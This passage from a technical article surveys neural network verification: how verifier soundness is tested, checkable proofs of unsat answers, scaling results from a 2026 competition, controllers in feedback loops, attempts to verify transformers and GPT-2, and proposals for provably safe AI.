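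The strict input rule may explain some of the penalties that NeuralSAT and nnenum received on safeNLP. If a verifier rounds a coordinate when it writes the counterexample to a file, the point can end up just outside the allowed input box. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference run is a floating-point calculation, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might be valid in one implementation and invalid in another.

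### Tests with known answers

The competition cannot detect a false unsat answer if nobody finds the counterexample. The SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this problem by generating its queries from 100 random 3-SAT formulas whose answers are known, half of them satisfiable. Edoardo Manino, who proposed the benchmark, turns each formula into a network with a single hidden layer, using gadgets similar to those in the NP-completeness proof. The layer has one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable.

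Each input ranges from 0 to 1. The first output, y₁, reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second, y₂, is positive if any input is strictly between 0 and 1. The query requires y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so it is sat exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

In these queries, y₂ is positive at points arbitrarily close to a solution. Because the network is continuous, y₂ must be exactly 0 at the solution itself, so a rounding error that makes a bound too tight in its last digit could exclude every solution.

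α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright nevertheless answered all 100 queries correctly. CORA answered 99 correctly and received one penalty. SuperSimple answered 65 correctly and received 14 penalties, possibly because of rounding, although the published results do not give the cause. The organisers did not use the known answers for scoring in 2026, but plan to explore doing so.

#### Hidden counterexamples

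Random formulas produce unusual networks, so Zhou, Shen and colleagues created SoundnessBench from trained networks. They chose random inputs and labels, and for half of the inputs they also picked a point near the edge of the box around the input. They trained each network to misclassify those points by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else in the boxes. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed.

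This produced 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. In the two networks where this distance was measured, the counterexamples averaged less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, while the boxes extended 0.2 or 0.5 from their centres. A gradient attack can easily miss such a small region. If a verifier returns unsat for a query with a planted counterexample, it must be wrong. The other half of the queries have no planted counterexample, so a developer cannot assume that unsat is always wrong.

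The next table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the vision transformers, which contain 20 of the 206 counterexamples.

| Verifier | False proofs | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 10 | average pooling |
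| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

An average-pooling layer replaces a small window of values with their average, then moves the window along and repeats. auto_LiRPA, the library that calculates bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, treated every such layer as if the window moved by exactly its own width. When the window moved by a different distance, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver, but nobody has identified the exact cause.

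α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both had the bug because they shared the auto_LiRPA library. SuperSimple is also built on auto_LiRPA. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code.

The competition has used its own versions of SoundnessBench. According to Kaulen and colleagues' description of the benchmark, every query in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so developers could know in advance that any unsat answer was wrong. The 2026 version mixes queries that have counterexamples with queries that don't. Five verifiers each proved 14 of its 60 queries, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the others.

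A verifier can also be tested when nobody knows the right answer. ACT runs sample inputs through the network and checks that every value falls within the range it calculated. A value outside its range reveals an error in the bounds. ACT still received its ten penalties despite this check, and tests can't prove a verifier correct, just as they can't prove a network correct.

### Proofs of unsat answers

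Modern verifiers are too large and too heavily optimised for anyone to verify their code directly. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the alternative, which SMT solvers already use. The verifier records a proof of each unsat answer, and a much simpler program checks the proof, so only the checker has to be correct.

The proof is a tree. Its root is the query, each branching point is a split, and each leaf is a case in which the linear constraints contradict one another. To prove the contradiction, the verifier supplies a multiplier for each constraint. For example, no x and z satisfy both

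2x + 4z ≤ 6 and x + 2z ≥ 4.

Multiplying the second inequality by 2 gives 2x + 4z ≥ 8, and subtracting this from the first gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the certificate. By Farkas' lemma, every contradictory set of linear constraints has such multipliers. Simplex may need many pivots to find them, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

Marabou uses a version of the lemma for equations and bounds. For the ramp query y ≥ 0.6, let a and b be the outputs of the two ReLUs. Let d and e be the amounts by which these outputs exceed their inputs, so that neither can be negative. The equations are:

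1. a − b − y = 0
2. a − x − d = 0
3. b − x + 0.5 − e = 0

The proof has one split, on ReLU(x), and two leaves.

- **Inactive.** Here a = 0. The multipliers are 1, 0 and 0, which select the first equation. Since b ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.6, its left side is at most −0.6, so it cannot be 0.
- **Active.** Here d = 0. The multipliers are 1, −1 and 1, and the combined equation is 0.5 − y + d − e = 0. Since e ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.6, its left side is at most −0.1.

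The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility, then does these two calculations. It needs no pivots and no rule for choosing splits.

### How reliable are the proofs, and what do they cost?

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou to produce proofs of its unsat answers that a checker can verify. In their tests, the checker rejected the certificates of only 77 proof-tree leaves, probably because of numerical instability in Marabou. The unsat answers were still correct. A rejected proof therefore means only that the recorded argument fails to establish the property, which may still be true.

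Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. The new checker calculates with exact numbers of any length. They also proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a proof, the constraints at the proof's root have no solution. This result covers the program that actually runs, rather than a separate mathematical model of it.

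The Imandra checker adds certainty, but on two sets of benchmarks it took on average about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as Marabou's original verification and checking. The checker handles ReLU networks, and Desmartin and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other piecewise linear activations.

Proofs may be harder to use with the fastest verifiers, which can split a query into hundreds of thousands of cases or more. A tree proof needs a certificate for every leaf, so it could be very large and slow to check. PICID helps by removing unnecessary steps, but verification is co-NP-complete, so most computer scientists would not expect every true property to have a short proof.

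Work on proofs has since spread beyond Marabou. Ladner and colleagues cite a method from NeuralSAT's developers for generating and checking proofs, and another that produces proofs using a simplified version of the network. The competition did not require proofs in 2026, but its organisers name requiring them as a long-term goal. With that rule in place, a false unsat answer would fail the check even if no other verifier found a counterexample.

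### What a checked proof leaves open

The Imandra theorem guarantees that the constraints at the root have no solution, but not that they describe the right network. Marabou reads the network file and simplifies the query before it starts recording a proof. If it misread an average-pooling layer as auto_LiRPA did, the checker would accept a correct proof about a different network. *TorchLean* cites a formally verified program that converts networks for the proof assistant Coq, which addresses part of this problem. There is no formal definition of the function an ONNX file represents, so a conversion from ONNX cannot be proved correct.

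The user also has to state the right property, with the right scaling of the inputs. Even if the checker's arithmetic is exact, the proof applies to a network that computes with real numbers, whereas a device rounds its results. A checked proof could establish that the classifier's total never exceeds 0.6, but a device that adds 0.1 and 0.2 first would still choose class A because of rounding.

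## How large a network can be verified, and for which properties?

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. The same verifier did not resolve more than a third of the queries on vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The size of the input region, the number of unstable ReLUs and the training method matter more.

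### Input regions and results in 2026

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks, taken from the detailed results that Ladner and colleagues published.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input region | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc_relu (drone controller) | 275 | ring-shaped sets of states, 6 inputs | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | boxes of distances, angles and speeds, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
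| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | every one of 3,072 pixel values, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | every pixel value, by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 36 of 45 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000–67 million | the square from −2 to 2, 2 inputs | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | from a single pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

Some of the queries on VGGNet16, a huge network that classifies photographs, let only one pixel vary. A convolutional layer passes such a change on to only a small patch of neurons, so most ReLUs in the early layers keep their state and much of the network behaves like a constant. Ladner and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 queries are of this kind, or how much each pixel may change when all of them vary. The result shows that a verifier can load a network of this size and compute bounds for it, but it is weak evidence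 that VGGNet16 is robust to ordinary noise.

For the vision transformers, every pixel value can change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Although the designers had already reduced the networks to two or three layers with three attention heads each, α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of the queries within the 100-second limit. It would probably solve a larger share on typical images, because the designers removed the queries that a method like CROWN could easily prove.

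The ACAS Xu input boxes are wide in physical terms, but they have only five dimensions, so a verifier can cut them into small pieces. Three verifiers solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. In 2017 the same properties took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The networks in TLLVerifyBench have only two inputs, and five verifiers solved every query, including those on networks with tens of millions of parameters, most of them zero.

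Small networks can also be hard to verify. Eleven of the 13 verifiers proved nothing about the 275-parameter controller. No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, and all 36 of α,β-CROWN's answers on them were counterexamples. These networks are binarised, so a neuron's output jumps from −1 to 1 when its input crosses zero, and two straight lines cannot enclose that jump tightly.

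### The same function with more unstable ReLUs

A program called Relusplitter separates the effect of unstable ReLUs from that of the function itself. It rewrites a network so that every output stays the same but more of the ReLUs are unstable. Suppose the input x of some ReLU always lies between 1 and 2. The ReLU is always active and outputs x, so a verifier handles it exactly. The same output can also be written as

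1.5 + ReLU(x − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x),

in which both ReLUs are unstable. At x = 1.5 the triangle relaxation now allows an output of 1.75, although the true value is still 1.5. The property has not changed, but a verifier may now need to split to prove it.

The competition's Relusplitter benchmark mixes queries from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, with rewritten versions that have three times the time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries, while PyRAT solved 94 and Bright 82. The published totals combine the original and rewritten queries, so they do not show how much harder the rewriting made the queries.

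### Certified training

If extra unstable ReLUs make a network harder to verify, training can make it easier by discouraging them. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, on each training image. Certified training reduces a guaranteed upper limit on the loss over a whole box around the image. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Interval arithmetic gives a range for every class's score over the box.
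2. The program takes the worst combination, with the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class.
3. It calculates the loss for these scores and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The worst combination may be one that no input produces, so this method can penalise a network for errors that it never makes. MTL-IBP, a newer method, mixes two losses:

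(1 − α) · (loss at the worst input an attack finds) + α · (loss from the intervals).

The true worst case lies between the attack's underestimate and the intervals' overestimate. Increasing α makes the network easier to verify but gives it less freedom to fit the data.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and its wide version has more neurons per layer.

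| Images and allowed change | Network | Correct | Proved correct and robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

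The CIFAR-10 rows show that training CNN-7 to withstand changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 26 percentage points. The loss relative to ordinary training is probably larger, but the test did not include a network trained that way.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and running those one after another would take about 35 days. The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. For changes of 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved fewer images robust on the wide CNN-7 than on the normal one, but the wide network may still be the more robust of the two. If all the images whose queries timed out were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the normal one on 72.6%. Kaulen concludes that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees in a reasonable time.

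### Networks inside control loops

A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. The property usually concerns the machine, for example that a car never comes too close to the one ahead. To prove it, a tool starts with a set of possible states and calculates a range for the network's output. It then uses the machine's equations of motion to calculate a set containing every state the machine could reach before the network runs again, and repeats the process from that set.

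Errors in the computed range can grow at every step. Suppose the ramp network controls a system whose next state is x − y, where y is the ramp's output, and x starts between 0.2 and 0.3. In that range y equals x, so the next state is exactly 0. A tool that keeps only separate intervals for x and y computes a range from −0.1 to 0.1. After the second step the range is −0.2 to 0.1, and after the third it is −0.3 to 0.1, although the real state stays at 0. To avoid these errors, the tool has to record how y depends on x.

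Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition for such systems, in which the participants applied four tools to 12 benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks show the scale of the problems:

| System | Controller | Requirement | Times the network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | 50 |
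| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 hidden layers of ReLUs | stay within fixed limits for 20 seconds | 20 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | reach a target region within 10 seconds | 50 |

The networks are tiny compared with image classifiers, and the starting regions can be narrow. For instance, the unicycle's two position coordinates each vary by only 0.05.

All four tools are designed to preserve the link between state and output. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can describe curved sets. CROWN-Reach combines α,β-CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, which are polynomial approximations of the motion with a guaranteed error term. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion. immrax also uses CROWN's bounds, but it models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results apply to a slightly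 different system.

Another approach checks single steps instead of following the machine through time. The designer trains a second function, V, called a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a state is from the target. If a verifier proves that V decreases at every step from every state in a region the machine cannot leave, the machine approaches the target however long it runs. The lsnc_relu benchmark uses this idea, with a small ReLU network approximating the drone's equations of motion so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and the designers would have to bound its error separately before applying the result to a real drone.

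### Language models

Large language models are transformers, and their attention layers create two difficulties that ReLU classifiers do not have. Attention gives each word, or token, a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from the other tokens. The network scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the input, and then turns the scores into weights with softmax. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) says that transformers are extremely difficult to verify because of complex operations such as these products.

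Softmax adds to the problem because its weights always sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Suppose three tokens carry the values 0, 1 and 2, and each score lies between 0 and 1. Bounding each weight separately shows only that the weighted average is at least 0.47. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove that the true minimum always occurs when each score is at one end of its range. The tokens with the smallest values take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest, so three tokens require testing only four combinations, and the smallest average among them is 0.64.

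The tests used small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. With 16 tokens and pixel changes of up to 0.03, the method proved 77.8% of correctly classified images robust, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits, it proved only 1.2% robust, compared with 0.1% for CROWN. The method finds the exact minimum when scores vary independently within their ranges, but in a real network the scores depend on one another.

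#### Attention in GPT-2

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked properties of individual attention heads in two versions of the language model GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. An attention head is a part of a layer that computes its own set of weights for the input tokens. One property is that a head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when the input changes slightly.

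Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of the smaller model that attend to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could certify one head on every sentence and the other on only one sentence. This is partly because the second head attended to the repeated word in only 36 of the 60 sentences even when they were unchanged.

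The input region is extremely small. GPT-2 represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the changes apply to those numbers. According to Zhang and colleagues, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the smallest change that would turn one token into another. A proof about this region may help researchers understand the head, but it covers no sentence other than the original.

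Zhang and colleagues derive guaranteed bounds for the first layer. Their results for deeper layers and the complete model depend on an error estimate from sampled inputs, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests. They also derive a guaranteed bound on the error, but it is much looser, so these results use the estimate and are strong evidence rather than proofs. On the larger model, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes for each. Attacks showed that at most 90.9% could be stable.

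#### One layer at a time

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a region that contains real sentences. For each token, they compute the smallest convex set containing the embeddings of its synonyms. This covers every combination of synonyms without listing them. A 20-word sentence with six choices for each word has about 3.7 quadrillion versions.

Ladner and Althoff check whether a simpler network that researchers use to interpret a layer stays close to the original layer throughout the region, which is an equivalence query as described earlier. They ran these checks on GPT-2 and other open models, the largest of which has about 2 billion parameters. Verifiers cannot yet propagate the region through the whole model, so they construct a new region at each layer from the values that the reworded sentences produce there. Each proof covers one layer,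 and the proofs do not combine into a guarantee about the model's answer.

A faster verifier would not necessarily prove GPT-2 robust. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, the model's prediction of the next token changed for 21% of the sentences. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a sentence can often continue in several acceptable ways. To separate harmless changes from failures, a verifier would need a definition of an unacceptable continuation.

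#### What a specification would have to contain

For a chatbot, a useful safety property might be that no prompt produces instructions for making a weapon. A query would need a formula that separates such instructions from harmless chemistry, and a set of prompts that includes the ones an attacker might invent, but nobody has either. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A convex set containing them all would consist almost entirely of points that correspond to no text.

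The model also produces its answer one token at a time, often with random choices, and each token becomes part of the next input. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) addresses this part of the problem. PCTL is a logic for statements about probability and time, such as "the probability that a given word appears within five steps is below 1%". It can express properties of a sequence precisely, but someone still has to define which sequences are harmful.

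A more modest option is to verify a small filter in front of the language model. The safeNLP benchmark does this with a classifier of about 4,000 parameters, which could detect, for example, when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns the sentence into numbers, and the proof does not cover that step.

### Should advanced AI come with formal guarantees?

Despite these limits, some researchers want proofs to be central to making advanced AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The cruise-control benchmark is a small example. Its world model is a set of equations for two cars, its specification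 is a minimum distance between them, and its verifier is a tool such as CORA.

The main reason for scepticism is that a proof holds only under the assumptions of its world model. In this example, the equations use a fixed coefficient for air drag and assume that the car ahead brakes in one particular way, so the proof does not cover ice on the road or a car that brakes harder. For an AI system that talks to millions of people or runs a company, the world model would have to predict human behaviour, and no existing model does so reliably.

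Supporters can reply that engineers already certify aircraft and bridges with imperfect models. A proof makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can measure them, add safety margins and switch the system off when one fails. This reply is convincing for a narrow task with well-understood physics, such as keeping a drone stable. It is much weaker for harms that nobody can yet define, because engineers have no assumption to measure.

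#### Verifying code in place of the network

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Tegmark proposes not deploying the most powerful networks. Developers would instead use them to discover algorithms. An AI system would then write the algorithms as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. A person would write the specification and check the proof with a small program, which Tegmark puts at 300 lines of Python. Users would need to trust only this checker, as with proofs of unsat answers.

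Tegmark reports that AI systems' success rate at proving existing code correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the systems had to write both the code and the proof, they succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A failed attempt is inconvenient but not dangerous, because it leaves the user with no proof rather than a false one.

This approach avoids the problem of network size, because the verifier never has to analyse the network. It suits tasks that people can specify, such as sorting a list or encrypting a message. It is less clear how it would work for recognising pedestrians or holding a conversation. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. Even if he is right, someone still has to specify what the code should do.

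#### Proofs based on how a network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) leave the network unchanged and try to shorten the proof by first working out how the network computes its answer. They studied small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible list, which takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. A proof that uses an explanation of the network's mechanism can cover many lists at once, but it usually guarantees a lower accuracy because the explanation leaves out small effects, for which the proof must assume the worst case.

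The idea could help with larger networks if researchers can explain them accurately enough, but Ladner and Althoff's results give some reason for doubt. They tested whether the 20 most active features at one layer of GPT-2 would stay among the most active when words were replaced with synonyms. Even after retraining the simpler network to be easier to verify, they could prove this for only two or three of the features. They attribute this largely to GPT-2's sensitivity to such changes. If so, a short and accurate explanation of its behaviour on all similar sentences may not exist, and a proof would need either a longer explanation or a network trained to be easier to explain.
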